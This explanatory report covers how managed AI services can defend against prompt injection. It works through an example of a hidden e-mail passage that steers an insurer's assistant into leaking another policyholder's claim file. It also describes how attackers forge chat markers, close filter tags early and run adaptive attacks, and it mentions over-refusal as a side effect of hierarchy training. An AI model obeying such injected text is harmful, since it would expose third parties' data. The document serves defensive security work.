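# Security controls a managed AI service should provide for secure deployment

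## How a managed AI service handles a request, and where it can be attacked

A managed AI service is a large language model that one company runs on its own machines and other organisations use through an interface, without access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) or the software that serves it. Most organisations that use GPT or Claude get them this way. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 security studies, attributes this to the accelerator chips, data and engineers needed to train and run a large model, which few organisations have. It also notes that, unlike older hosted machine learning, these services receive commands and the material to work on through the same channel, ordinary language, and many organisations share the same running software.

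A request involves several parties. The provider operates the model, the serving software and the interface. The customer is the organisation that builds an application on the service (Zhou and colleagues call it the developer), and the end user is the person who works with that application. Resellers may relay traffic between the provider and the customer. The e-mails, web pages and documents that the application passes to the model are outside content, written by people who have no dealings with the service.

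A car insurer, for example, might build an assistant on such a service to read policyholders' e-mails, look up their claims in the insurer's database and send replies. The insurer is the customer, and a claims clerk who asks the assistant to work through the morning's inbox is the end user. The policyholders' e-mails are outside content, and the policyholders themselves are neither customers nor end users of the service. Suppose one e-mail looks like a question about a dented door, but its sender has added a passage that the clerk will not notice, with instructions for the assistant to fetch another policyholder's claim file and mail it to an outside address.

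### The path of one request

The path begins in the insurer's software, which gathers the standing instructions (the system prompt), the clerk's request, a list of tools the model may call, and the text of the e-mail. The insurer controls this step, including how it labels each piece of text.

That label is the role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models ought to behave, defines five roles: system for messages that OpenAI adds, developer for the application's builder, user for the end user, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for the output of programs. The role also fixes authority. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages, while tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants them some. (OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully live up to the document. Roles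 also differ between services: Anthropic's interface, for example, takes tool results inside a user message.)

The customer can easily get the label wrong. OpenAI describes the user role as covering end users' input but also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". An insurer that pastes the e-mail into a user message as plain, unquoted text therefore gives the e-mail's sender the same authority as the clerk. Customers may also send assistant messages that the model never wrote, and the provider has only the customer's label to show where any message came from.

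The application sends the bundle to the provider with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. Software at the provider's gateway checks the key, enforces rate limits and content policies, and meters usage for billing. The provider controls the check, but the customer looks after the key, and the gateway cannot distinguish the insurer from a thief who has it. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of controls from the American research institute, therefore includes encryption and access control for API keys. Even when the key is used legitimately, checking it does not establish who wrote the e-mail.

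The gateway may also examine content. Foundry, the platform through which Microsoft sells models, checks prompts and responses for harmful material in real time, against configured thresholds. After a request passes the gateway, the provider may add more text to the prompt. OpenAI may insert system messages that the customer does not know about, and Microsoft's service can add data from a store that the customer has connected or from a web address in the prompt. The prompt that reaches the model can therefore differ from the one the insurer sent.

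Next, the serving software applies a chat template, the rule that turns labelled messages into one sequence of tokens. A token is a unit of text, typically a word or a piece of one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "un", "believ" and "able". The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is deterministic, and its vocabulary does not change once training has begun. After this step, roles exist only as markers in the sequence, usually reserved tokens that ordinary text should never produce. The provider controls the template and the tokenizer.

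The model uses the sequence to compute probabilities for the next token. The serving software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. The provider controls this step too. Microsoft describes its hosted models as stateless, meaning that the models themselves store no prompts. To continue a conversation, the application or a storage feature of the service must resend the earlier messages. If a hostile e-mail enters that history, every later request includes it until someone removes it.

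The provider may screen the output before returning it. Sometimes that output is a request to use a tool. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own; it outputs the tool's name and arguments in a structured form, and for most tools the customer's code runs the tool. In the insurer's case, the code runs the database query and sends the result back in a new request with the whole conversation so far. This repeats until the model returns an ordinary answer or stops for some other reason. Stealing the claim file takes two such calls, a lookup and an outgoing e-mail, and the insurer's own code carries out both and can refuse either.

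Tools that run on the provider's side don't have that stopping point. Anthropic's servers usually run web search, page fetching and code execution themselves, and pass the results to the model before any response reaches the customer. A hostile web page can therefore enter the conversation before the customer's code can inspect it.

Both the provider and the customer can keep logs. For abuse monitoring, Microsoft uses algorithms to check for signs that a customer is breaking the product terms. It may then select a sample of prompts and responses for review, first by AI models and, where necessary, by authorised employees. Customers can apply to have the human review and its associated storage switched off. Because these records are kept for the provider's purposes, the insurer must keep its own log if it wants to know which lookups its code ran and which replies were sent outside the company.

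### Layers and trust boundaries

Zhou and colleagues divide this machinery into five layers: model supply (training data, weights, fine-tuned versions), the inference runtime that executes the model, the interface (including its gateway and metering), context assembly, and output and its downstream use. With a public interface, the provider runs the first three layers and the customer runs context assembly. They share control of the output, since the provider can filter the text but the customer's code usually acts on it. In a private deployment, which is common in finance and healthcare, the customer controls or audits the environment where the weights run.

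Between parties that have no reason to trust each other, Zhou and colleagues draw five trust boundaries. They collect published cases for each of them:

- **Client and interface.** Everything that an outside caller learns or influences passes through this boundary. Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 29% of the responses in commercial assistants' encrypted traffic from the lengths of the packets.
- **Tenant and tenant.** Customers share the runtime, and one customer's requests can affect the speed of another's. When Gu and colleagues audited 17 commercial providers in late 2024, they found eight that cached prompts, seven of which shared the cache across users, so that response times could leak what somebody else had sent.
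- **Privilege within the context.** This boundary runs through the assembled prompt and separates the customer's instructions, the end user's input and outside content, in falling order of authority.
- **Customer and provider.** The customer hands over data and gets back a claim about which model processed it. Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that served Llama models in mid-2024, and 11 gave output that did not match the reference weights.
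- **Provider and suppliers.** Datasets, checkpoints and software libraries come from elsewhere. One scan of the Hugging Face model hub turned up 91 malicious models.

Resellers complicate the boundary between customer and provider because the provider can be two companies. For some models made by other companies, Microsoft runs the hosting and the endpoint itself and does not pass prompts to the maker. For Claude, according to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, Anthropic runs the model, while Microsoft handles identity, billing and the interface. An insurer that wants to know who screens its prompts therefore has to ask about the specific model it is buying.

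The e-mail about the dented door doesn't rely on any of the technical leaks in that list. Its sender has no account with the service, cannot see the traffic and has never had access to the weights. At first, the e-mail has to cross only the boundary inside the prompt, which Zhou and colleagues observe is the one boundary with no enforcement point in current models. It can then do damage elsewhere, for instance by causing the contents of the conversation to be sent to an outside server.

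### Prompt injection and the missing checkpoint

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions the text's author had no authority to give. In direct injection, the end user types the text, as when a clerk tries to talk the assistant out of a rule the insurer has set. In indirect injection, the text sits in outside content. An attack through the insurer's e-mail would cross the instruction boundary, which separates text the model should obey from text it should only read.

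At the gateway, a separate program checks the key sent with each request. Text inside the prompt has no equivalent key, and no separate program to verify one. The model receives every kind of input as tokens in one sequence, and the same network that processes those tokens must also distinguish instructions from data.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give this a mathematical form. A model begins by replacing each token with its embedding, a list of numbers, and it uses the same table for all text. The word "send" has one embedding, whether the insurer wrote it or the stranger did. Now suppose that an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate that the observer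 can reach is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a distance of 0.9 one guess in twenty is still wrong. The error disappears only if the distributions do not overlap at all, and for raw embeddings they must overlap, because instructions and e-mails share a vocabulary.

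The argument is weaker for deeper layers of the network, where each representation also reflects the tokens around it, including role markers. Training might therefore, in principle, fully separate trusted and untrusted text there. Pant and colleagues assume without proof that it does not. They conclude that no mechanism working solely inside such a model can rule out prompt injection, but this conclusion does not address how rare training might make it. They expressly exempt checks outside the model, such as a separate program that decides whether a tool call may run.

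*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some evidence that the overlap is real. It describes small classifiers trained to predict a token's role from a model's internal activations. The training data was identical web text under different role markers, so only the marker distinguished the classes. In a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, the classifiers identified passages of the model's own reasoning as reasoning at 85% under their proper marker, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text. The marker made almost no difference, and the style of the writing accounted for nearly all of the result. This is one short conversation, but the paper reports that style also dominated in other models.

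Labels are still useful because they make the model more likely to treat the e-mail as content to read rather than instructions to follow. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice, but adds that they "do not create a hard security boundary".

### How far the comparison with SQL injection goes

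Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack security engineers already know. Applications use SQL to query databases, and in SQL injection an attacker types SQL commands into a field meant for data, such as a box on a web page, and the database executes them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C acknowledges the resemblance but argues that relying on it is dangerous.

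It holds for how the attack works. In his example, a recruiter's tool tells a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV asking for approval, and the model treats it as an instruction instead of data. The insurer's e-mail works the same way.

The remedy for SQL injection has no equivalent for prompt injection. A database engine processes commands and values differently, so programmers can use a parameterised query, which fixes the command and leaves a slot for the value. The engine will not execute anything an attacker puts in that slot. A language model has no such slot because, in David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prioritise instructions, marking the data and detecting attacks all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. David C considers it very possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection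 as completely as programmers can stop SQL injection.

Pant and colleagues prefer a different precedent, the buffer overflow, in which an attacker writes data into a computer's memory and the processor runs it as code. David C groups buffer overflows with SQL injection, as a problem with a proper fix. Pant and colleagues stress that computers stored code and data in the same memory from the start, and that containing the problem took roughly three decades of added protections in hardware, operating systems and programming languages. Their view is slightly more hopeful, since it suggests that somebody could build the missing separation into later systems. On either view, a customer buying a service today needs the separation to come from outside the model.

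David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component that someone without its privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but if the model can't be fixed, the designer has to plan for the worst case. For the insurer, that means assuming that anyone who writes to the inbox can directly operate the claims lookup and the outgoing mail. David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the insurer's assistant could open only the claims of the policyholder whose e-mail it was handling. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

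### Where the controls sit on the path

When assembling the prompt, the customer can label the e-mail as outside content, which has some effect if the provider has trained the model on such labels. When converting the prompt to tokens, the provider can keep reserved tokens out of untrusted text so that nobody can forge a label in an e-mail. A format check at the interface can reject requests whose messages, roles or tool results do not fit the published structure. Detectors at the gateway can screen incoming prompts and outgoing responses. Before a requested tool runs, ordinary code can check whether an assistant working on this e-mail may open the requested file or write to the requested address. Logs along the whole path can record attempted boundary violations, including failed tool calls, which may expose an attacker who is still refining the attack.

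## Separating instructions from user text and outside content

Labels in a prompt can mark which text a detector (a classifier that judges whether text is an attack) should scan, or which text the model should trust. Product documentation does not always distinguish these uses, but a service can support either one without the other. Suppose the insurer marks the e-mail about the dented door only for scanning, and the detector misses the hidden passage. The model then gives that passage whatever authority its message role carries. If the insurer instead labels the e-mail as untrusted and runs no detector, the model may well ignore the passage, but nobody learns about the attempted attack.

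### Labels for the detector: input tags in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models through its Bedrock platform, where customers can attach Guardrails, a set of configurable filters for prompts and responses. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* describes how a customer can limit filtering to certain parts of a prompt. The customer wraps each passage to be filtered in a pair of XML tags. The tag name consists of a prefix that AWS reserves and a suffix that the customer chooses and declares in the request. One prompt can contain several tagged passages, and Guardrails skip everything outside them.

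Separating the developer's instructions from user text lets filters skip the instructions, which saves money and time. It can also prevent false alarms. According to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a system prompt that assigns the model a role looks much like an attack that assigns it a different one, so a filter that read both could flag the developer's prompt.

If the prompt contains no tags, most of the filters scan all of it. The prompt-attack filter scans none of it, at least on the two API operations that use these tags (InvokeModel and its streaming variant), so an insurer that switches this filter on but forgets the tags gets no protection against prompt attacks.

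The insurer also has to decide what to tag for Guardrails to scan, and it should include the e-mails in the claims inbox. AWS gives the example of an application whose prompt contains a system prompt, search results from trusted documentation and a user's query, and suggests that only the query may need checking. That is sensible when the documentation is a company's own manuals. If the insurer did the same with the claims inbox, Guardrails would scan the text from the clerk, who is an employee, and skip the e-mail, which comes from a stranger. The mistake is easy to make because AWS defines prompt attacks as user prompts and tells customers to tag "user inputs".

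The suffix matters because the tags sit in the same text as the content they enclose. If the suffix never changes, a malicious user can close the tag early and place more text after it, which Guardrails then skip. AWS therefore recommends a new random string of 1 to 20 letters and digits for every request. A random suffix of *n* characters from an alphabet of *A* symbols has *A*ⁿ possible values. AWS does not specify whether capitals count as separate symbols, so the table uses the smaller alphabet of 36, which favours the attacker. The last column assumes that the attacker faces no penalty for wrong guesses.

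| Suffix | Possible values | Chance with one guess | Chance with 1,000 different guesses in one e-mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and known to the attacker | 1 | certain | certain |
| Random, 1 character | 36 | 1 in 36 | certain |
| Random, 3 characters | 46,656 | 1 in 46,656 | about 1 in 47 |
| Random, 8 characters | 2.8 trillion | 1 in 2.8 trillion | 1 in 2.8 billion |
| Random, 20 characters | 1.3 × 10³¹ | 1 in 1.3 × 10³¹ | 1 in 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

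A long suffix is hard to guess, and changing it for each request limits the damage if one leaks. If the insurer writes a 20-character suffix into its source code, it is as hard to guess as a new random one, but once it appears in a log or a reply, every later request is exposed. Changing the suffix helps less when it is short. An attacker who can make 46,656 separate attempts at a fixed three-character suffix is sure to find it. If the suffix changes each time, the same number of attempts still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, though each success exposes only one request.

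An attacker who guesses the tag correctly can only hide text from the filters. Neither AWS page describes any effect of the tags on the model, and customers should not assume one. Bedrock's newer Converse API selects the text to filter through a field attached to each block of content. This design is better because the boundary is no longer in the text, so an attacker cannot imitate a closing tag in an e-mail.

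A detector can also use source labels to judge how much authority each passage ought to have. In *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity*, Ul Alam, Islam and colleagues (2026) built a gateway that separates system, developer, user and retrieved text into segments in descending order of priority. It blocks a request if a low-priority segment matches a list of forbidden phrasings. On 150 samples, it blocked all 100 attacks and none of the 50 harmless requests, with a median delay of 0.04 milliseconds. The team wrote both the rules and the samples, and cautions that the result is not a guarantee. It also measured only what the gateway blocked, not what a model did with the text. The test therefore shows only that a gateway can use source labels with almost no delay.

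### Labels for the model: roles and document fields

For the model, the basic label is the role. The idea of ranking roles by authority, the instruction hierarchy, comes from a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, which put system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output. OpenAI later inserted the developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, counting down from the highest. Then

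Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if that intersection contains anything; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Each role may narrow the options that higher roles leave open, and the model ignores an instruction that would leave no options.

Applied literally, this rule can fail to block the hidden passage in the insurer's e-mail, which asks for another policyholder's file. If the insurer's system prompt tells the assistant to answer the inbox politely and doesn't mention other people's files, the request conflicts with no instruction, so the rule allows it. OpenAI's Model Spec avoids this problem by giving tool output no authority by default. The insurer can also prevent it with a developer message that forbids the assistant to open any claim except the sender's. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes hierarchy, which concerns which of two conflicting instructions prevails, from separation, which concerns whether the model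 treats data as instructions at all. An application usually needs separation for outside content.

Either way, the text has to arrive under the right label, which for the e-mail cannot be the user role. The insurer needs a separate field for documents, so that the provider's software, rather than the insurer's string-joining, marks the boundary between instructions and document. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, added such a field to open-weight models as an extra role called "input". To test commercial models, which had no such role, they built a dummy tool that only returned the document, so that it arrived as tool output. An insurer can similarly have the assistant fetch each e-mail through a tool. This takes an extra model call, but it puts the stranger's text in the role that the provider has trained the model to treat as untrusted.

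Some customers will want finer grades of trust. The insurer might rank its claims handbook above mail from a known policyholder, and that above mail from an unknown address. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes labelling any stretch of text with a numbered privilege level, independently of message roles. Its benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of conflicting instructions. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the results for ten leading models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 42.7% accuracy. GPT-5.4 reached 39.5%, though it had scored above 99% on conventional tests with two levels. On these figures, a service that let customers define a dozen trust levels would be offering a control that models do not reliably enforce.

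### Spotlighting: changing how outside content looks

Customers cannot retrain a hosted model, but they can change how they present documents to it. Spotlighting, which Microsoft Research introduced in March 2024, is a family of techniques for doing this.

*Delimiting* puts a marker before and after the outside content, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions between them. If the sender of the insurer's e-mail knows the marker, they can write a closing one and put instructions after it. A fixed Bedrock suffix has the same weakness. *Marking* runs a signal through the entire text, for instance by replacing every space with an unusual character. The passage about the claim file then carries the same signal as the sentences about the door, so the untrusted text doesn't seem to end at any single point. *Encoding* rewrites the document in a form such as base-64, which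 represents any data with 64 plain characters. The hidden passage then doesn't look like an instruction, but the model has to decode the document well enough to answer the question about the door, so encoding suits only capable models.

According to Microsoft's announcement of the commercial version, spotlighting cut the success rate of indirect injection against GPT-family models from over 50% to below 2% in the 2024 experiments, without harming the models' task performance. Those models are now old, so a customer should test the model it uses before relying on the figure.

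Microsoft offers the encoding form of spotlighting as a managed feature, still in preview. It is part of Prompt Shields, Microsoft's detector for prompt attacks, but it is off by default and must be turned on separately. The insurer could therefore have Microsoft scan the e-mail for hidden instructions and still send it to the model unencoded. The announcement describes spotlighting as a transformation that signals lower trust, but in its sample response the feature returns a list of findings with risk levels, as a detector would. A customer should check whether it is getting the transformation or the detector.

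Microsoft doesn't charge for the feature, but warns that encoding adds tokens and can push large documents over the input limit. It doesn't say how many tokens to expect. Base-64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so a 3,000-character e-mail becomes 4,000 characters. The number of tokens probably grows faster, because tokenizers store common English words as single tokens, and those words don't appear in the encoded text. If English averages four characters per token and encoded text two (an assumption, since tokenizers differ), the e-mail grows from 750 tokens to 2,000. The application resends the conversation after every tool call, so the insurer would pay for the extra tokens several times. The feature works only through the Chat Completions interface, and replies occasionally mention base-64 when the user hasn't asked about it.

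### Training a model to keep the channels apart

Delimiters and encodings work only if the model respects them, and a provider can train it to do so. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) established this approach with an interface that takes the prompt and the data through two separate channels. A front end joins them with reserved tokens and removes exact copies of those tokens from the data, so that an e-mail, for example, cannot contain a real boundary. Close imitations pass this filter, and only training can get the model to ignore them. *StruQ* trains the model on a standard instruction dataset. Half the examples are unchanged, a quarter have an unrelated instruction added to the data, and the last quarter also have a false sign that the original task is over. The target response always answers the real instruction, so the model learns to ignore instructions in the data channel.

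On two 7-billion-parameter models, this cut the success rate of every hand-written attack tested to 2% or less. Automated attacks that search for effective wording still worked 9% of the time on the Llama model and 36% on Mistral, and an attack that uses the model's internals worked more than half the time on both. These numbers are only of historical interest, but automated attacks also did far better than fixed ones against trained models in later tests.

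*SecAlign* (2024) kept the two channels and changed the lesson. StruQ shows the model only the right answer, while SecAlign shows it a pair for the same attacked prompt *x*: a desirable answer *y*₊, which responds to the real instruction, and an undesirable one *y*₋, which responds to the injected instruction. Training minimises

L = −log σ( β log [π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*)] )

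where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the desirable answer more than the original did. Nobody has to label anything by hand, because the policy defines which answer is right.

*Meta-SecAlign* found a serious flaw in SecAlign by testing it on a larger model and harder tasks. On AgentDojo, a test in which assistants work with tools such as e-mail and files, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 59.8% of its ordinary tasks without the defence and 6.2% with it. SecAlign's training examples always had the false instruction at the end of the data, and the model had apparently learned to ignore whatever came last, including the user's request. Chen and colleagues fixed this by putting the false instruction at the start of the data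 in about half of the cases and having the original model write the training answers. Task completion rose to 84.5%, above the undefended model's score, though they could only partly explain why. Attack success on the same test fell from 14.7% to 1.9%.

In their comparison with commercial models, the results depended heavily on the test. On AgentDojo, which counts an attack as successful only if the model calls a harmful tool, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 0.2% of cases and against Gemini 3 Pro in 2.3%. On SEP, a set of 9,160 tasks with an unrelated and mostly harmless instruction hidden in the data, the same two models followed that instruction in 52.6% and 74.6% of cases. This is likely because these models have learned to spot malicious requests more than to ignore instructions in data. If so, the insurer's assistant might refuse to mail out a stranger's file but still obey an e-mail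 that asked it to describe a weak claim as strong.

Against attackers who adapt to the defence, Meta-SecAlign fared badly, and Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, give two reasons. (The lead author of *StruQ*, *Meta-SecAlign* and *SecPO* is the same person, Sizhe Chen.) One reason lies in the formula above, which measures the new model against the original model's behaviour on the *attacked* prompt. The original obeys many attacks, so the comparison holds the new model close to bad behaviour. An ideal model would satisfy two conditions. Given an attacked prompt, it would respond as though the attack were absent:

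π\*(·|*x* attacked) = π\*(·|*x* clean)

Given a clean prompt, it would respond like the original:

π\*(·|*x* clean) = π₀(·|*x* clean)

Together, these give π\*(·|*x* attacked) = π₀(·|*x* clean). Nobody has the ideal model, but running the original model on the clean prompt gives the right-hand side. SecPO puts that value in the denominators and keeps the rest of the formula unchanged.

The other reason is that earlier defences trained on weak attacks. For each training example, SecPO lets an attacking model make up to 240 attempts against the current version of the defended model, then trains on the most effective attempt. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 chips. For Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model more than three times as large, training reused the stored attacks and took 7 hours on 8 chips. The table gives attack success rates for that model.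 In the adaptive tests, the attacker had up to 800 attempts per task, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed attacks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| SEP, adaptive attack | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, adaptive attack | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP-Bench, agent tasks in 12 areas | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

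Meta-SecAlign stops nearly all the fixed attacks but does less well against adaptive ones. SecPO still has a large lead in the adaptive rows, and the model did about as well as the undefended one on ordinary work. The evidence is limited because Chen and colleagues tested their own defence, switched off the model's reasoning mode, and used only 80 cases for the adaptive AgentDojo figure (so 8.8% is seven cases). The approach also assumes that the application correctly tells the model which text is untrusted. If the insurer pastes the e-mail into the clerk's message, none of these numbers apply to it.

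The attacks that ought to worry an insurer most are injected instructions that resemble the real task, such as a request for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the user has asked for a diagnosis. An e-mail that asks the assistant to overstate the damage to a door is another example. The DTaP results include 481 cases of this kind. The attacks succeeded in 12.3% of them against SecPO and in 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign.

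### Training on the hierarchy

StruQ and its successors have one trusted channel and one untrusted one. A commercial service has more roles, and must also resolve conflicts between the developer's instructions and the end user's. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace and colleagues' original training taught models to follow lower-ranking requests that are consistent with higher-ranking ones and to ignore those that conflict.

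*IH-Challenge* describes OpenAI's current public method. Each exercise contains a simple instruction from a high-ranking role (such as keeping a PIN secret), a blank space for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that grades the response. During training, a second model fills the space with an attack and refines it against the model being trained. The exercises are simple so that a failure probably comes from the conflict between instructions rather than the difficulty of the task, and so that a program can grade them, since a program is much harder to fool than a model acting as judge.

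Guo and colleagues applied this to GPT-5-Mini. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They also hired 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty of usually $510 per combination of model and task type. The attackers broke 36.2% of the tasks given to the original model and 11.7% of those given to the retrained one. On an internal set of fixed prompt injections, the retrained model resisted 100% of attacks, up from 44% for the original. That set can no longer measure progress, and an automated attacker that kept learning still steadily raised its success rate against the retrained model.

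The training lowered users' preference score for the model's replies from 0.46 to 0.40, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat from 0.71 to 0.66. The team also had to include exercises in which a request only looks forbidden. Without them, the model was somewhat more robust but refused more and scored much lower on helpfulness (0.61 instead of 0.77). An insurer's assistant that refused too much would, for example, decline to discuss a claim number because claim numbers are sometimes confidential.

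### Marking the source in the embeddings

Pant and colleagues begin their argument with the single embedding table, which gives a token the same numbers whoever wrote it. A provider can make the numbers depend on the token's role. Instructional segment embedding (ISE), proposed in 2024, does this by adding a learned offset for each role. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed rotation instead. It splits the numbers into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees if the token belongs to data, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). This adds no parameters, but the model does need a round of fine-tuning.

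The ASIDE paper measured separation with the SEP dataset in its original design. The tester puts an unrelated instruction once in the instruction part of the prompt and once in the data part. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the instruction part but not in the data part, so refusing everything does not raise its score. Compared with models that used delimiters and a written explanation, ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points across six models, with no attack examples in the training. ISE brought no consistent gain. Its offset was perfectly detectable in the first layer, but in later layers it was no easier to detect than ordinary delimiters.

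With ASIDE, a simple classifier could tell instructions from data without error from the first layer on, so the two distributions in Pant and colleagues' formula no longer overlap there. This reduced injection but did not stop it. The average success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1% on one set of indirect attacks and from 14.7% to 4.9% on another. A model could therefore receive the e-mail about the door with every word marked as data and still obey it some of the time. The experiments cover only small models and single exchanges, so they don't show how the method would work in a large model that calls tools for an hour.

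*LTBD* (2026) trains only a few delimiter tokens, without changing the model itself. It reports results much better than those of prompting-based defences and competitive with full retraining. All of these methods need access to the serving software or the weights, so a customer cannot add them to a hosted model.

### Which settings a service should expose

Customers have little evidence to use when they compare services. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defences on production services less than half as often as they test attacks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a useful test design. It presents each conflict between instructions twice, once with labels and once as plain joined-up text, and adds a matched version without any conflict. The difference between the first two scores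 shows how much the labels contribute, and the third score shows whether the model simply refuses more. A provider could publish all three scores for every model it sells, alongside a success rate for adaptive attacks.

Every interface should include a separate field for outside content as standard, and anything in that field should have no authority by default. This default could block legitimate instructions, since documents sometimes contain requests that people want carried out, such as a policyholder's "please send the cheque to my new address". The loss may be small, because SecPO's model completed 71.7% of the 60 tasks in AgentDyn, a test in which the data should change what the assistant does next, and the undefended model completed the same share. For the remaining cases, the customer should be able to grant authority explicitly, in a developer message that names what the assistant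 may do in response to instructions in a document.

Trained separation should always be on. Meta-SecAlign shows that a provider could let customers adjust its strength, since blending the original and defended weights trades some security for a little performance. But most customers would have no sound basis for choosing a setting, and one whose task was wrongly refused would be tempted to weaken the protection for every task.

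Detectors should scan all text except what the developer wrote, unless the customer exempts a passage. Bedrock instead scans only the text that the customer tags, so if the customer forgets the tags, the text goes unscanned without warning. A service that receives messages with roles can identify the system prompt and skip it, which addresses AWS's fair concern about flagging system prompts. Scanning everything else takes time and money, so a customer with a large, trusted document store has good reason to exempt it. Where a service uses tags inside the text, its client software should generate a random 20-character suffix for each request, because customers gain nothing from choosing their own.

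Spotlighting is the one setting that can reasonably stay off by default. It adds tokens and sometimes spoils replies, and its benefit on a model with trained separation is unproven. Guo and colleagues' results with related additions, such as repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the lower one, suggest some caution. Some of these additions helped the original GPT-5-Mini, but on the retrained model they added little robustness and caused a larger loss in capability, and a few made both worse. An insurer whose assistant reads strangers' mail and can send replies has a stronger case for turning spotlighting on than a company that summarises its own reports, provided the insurer first measures attack success and ordinary performance with and without it.

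## Keeping reserved tokens out of untrusted text

The model receives roles and document fields as markers in a single sequence of tokens. A label on the insurer's e-mail therefore gives little protection if its sender can write markers too.

*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains a popular library for running open-weight models, shows how a chat template produces that sequence from a user's greeting, the assistant's reply and a second message from the user. The template for Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, joins the messages into one string, with a marker for the user or the assistant before each message and an end marker after it. Other models use other markers, and a model that receives the wrong ones performs much worse.

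The insurer's system prompt, the clerk's request and the e-mail about the dented door are joined into one string. If the e-mail contains the characters of the marker that opens a system message, the string appears to hold two system messages, one from the insurer and one from a stranger.

### One string, two encodings

The tokenizer determines whether the model receives a marker as one reserved token or several ordinary ones. In Hugging Face's library, the `split_special_tokens` setting controls this. The library's *Tokenizer* reference page gives the example of a three-character marker for the start of a text, which becomes one reserved token by default and three ordinary tokens when the setting is on. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song et al., 2026) points out that the twelve-character marker that opens a message in Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, can become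 one reserved token or six ordinary ones. Both versions decode to the same bytes, so the request, the assembled prompt and the audit log look the same.

In a managed service, only the provider can decide between them, because it runs the tokenizer. The default may well be unsafe. Zhan and colleagues tested version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, by putting six chat and tool markers into user messages and tool results. All six reached the model as reserved tokens. A provider that hosted open-weight models this way, without further precautions, would let the e-mail's sender write real message boundaries.

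According to the source code of MaxText, a library for training language models, OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, can raise an error when it finds marker text, encode the text as ordinary tokens or encode it as reserved tokens. Only markers that the template writes should become reserved tokens.

Raising an error is safe, but it also blocks harmless requests, such as an e-mail in which a programmer quotes a marker. A sender could also add a marker on purpose to keep the assistant from processing a claim. Deleting or escaping the marker (adding characters so that it no longer matches) lets the request through but alters the text. StruQ's front end deletes markers, so afterwards nobody can tell whether the data contained one. Customers can escape markers themselves only if they know what the markers look like, and a provider of closed models may not publish them.

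Encoding the marker as ordinary tokens preserves the full text of the e-mail, and the service doesn't have to reject any messages. The service has to encode the e-mail separately, before joining it to the template's markers. If it joins them first and then tokenizes the whole string, the tokenizer cannot distinguish the stranger's markers from the template's. With an interface that accepts labelled messages, a provider can treat the content of every message this way, including the insurer's own, because the template adds the markers and customers don't need to write them. A provider can't offer this protection through an interface that takes a single string with the markers already in it.

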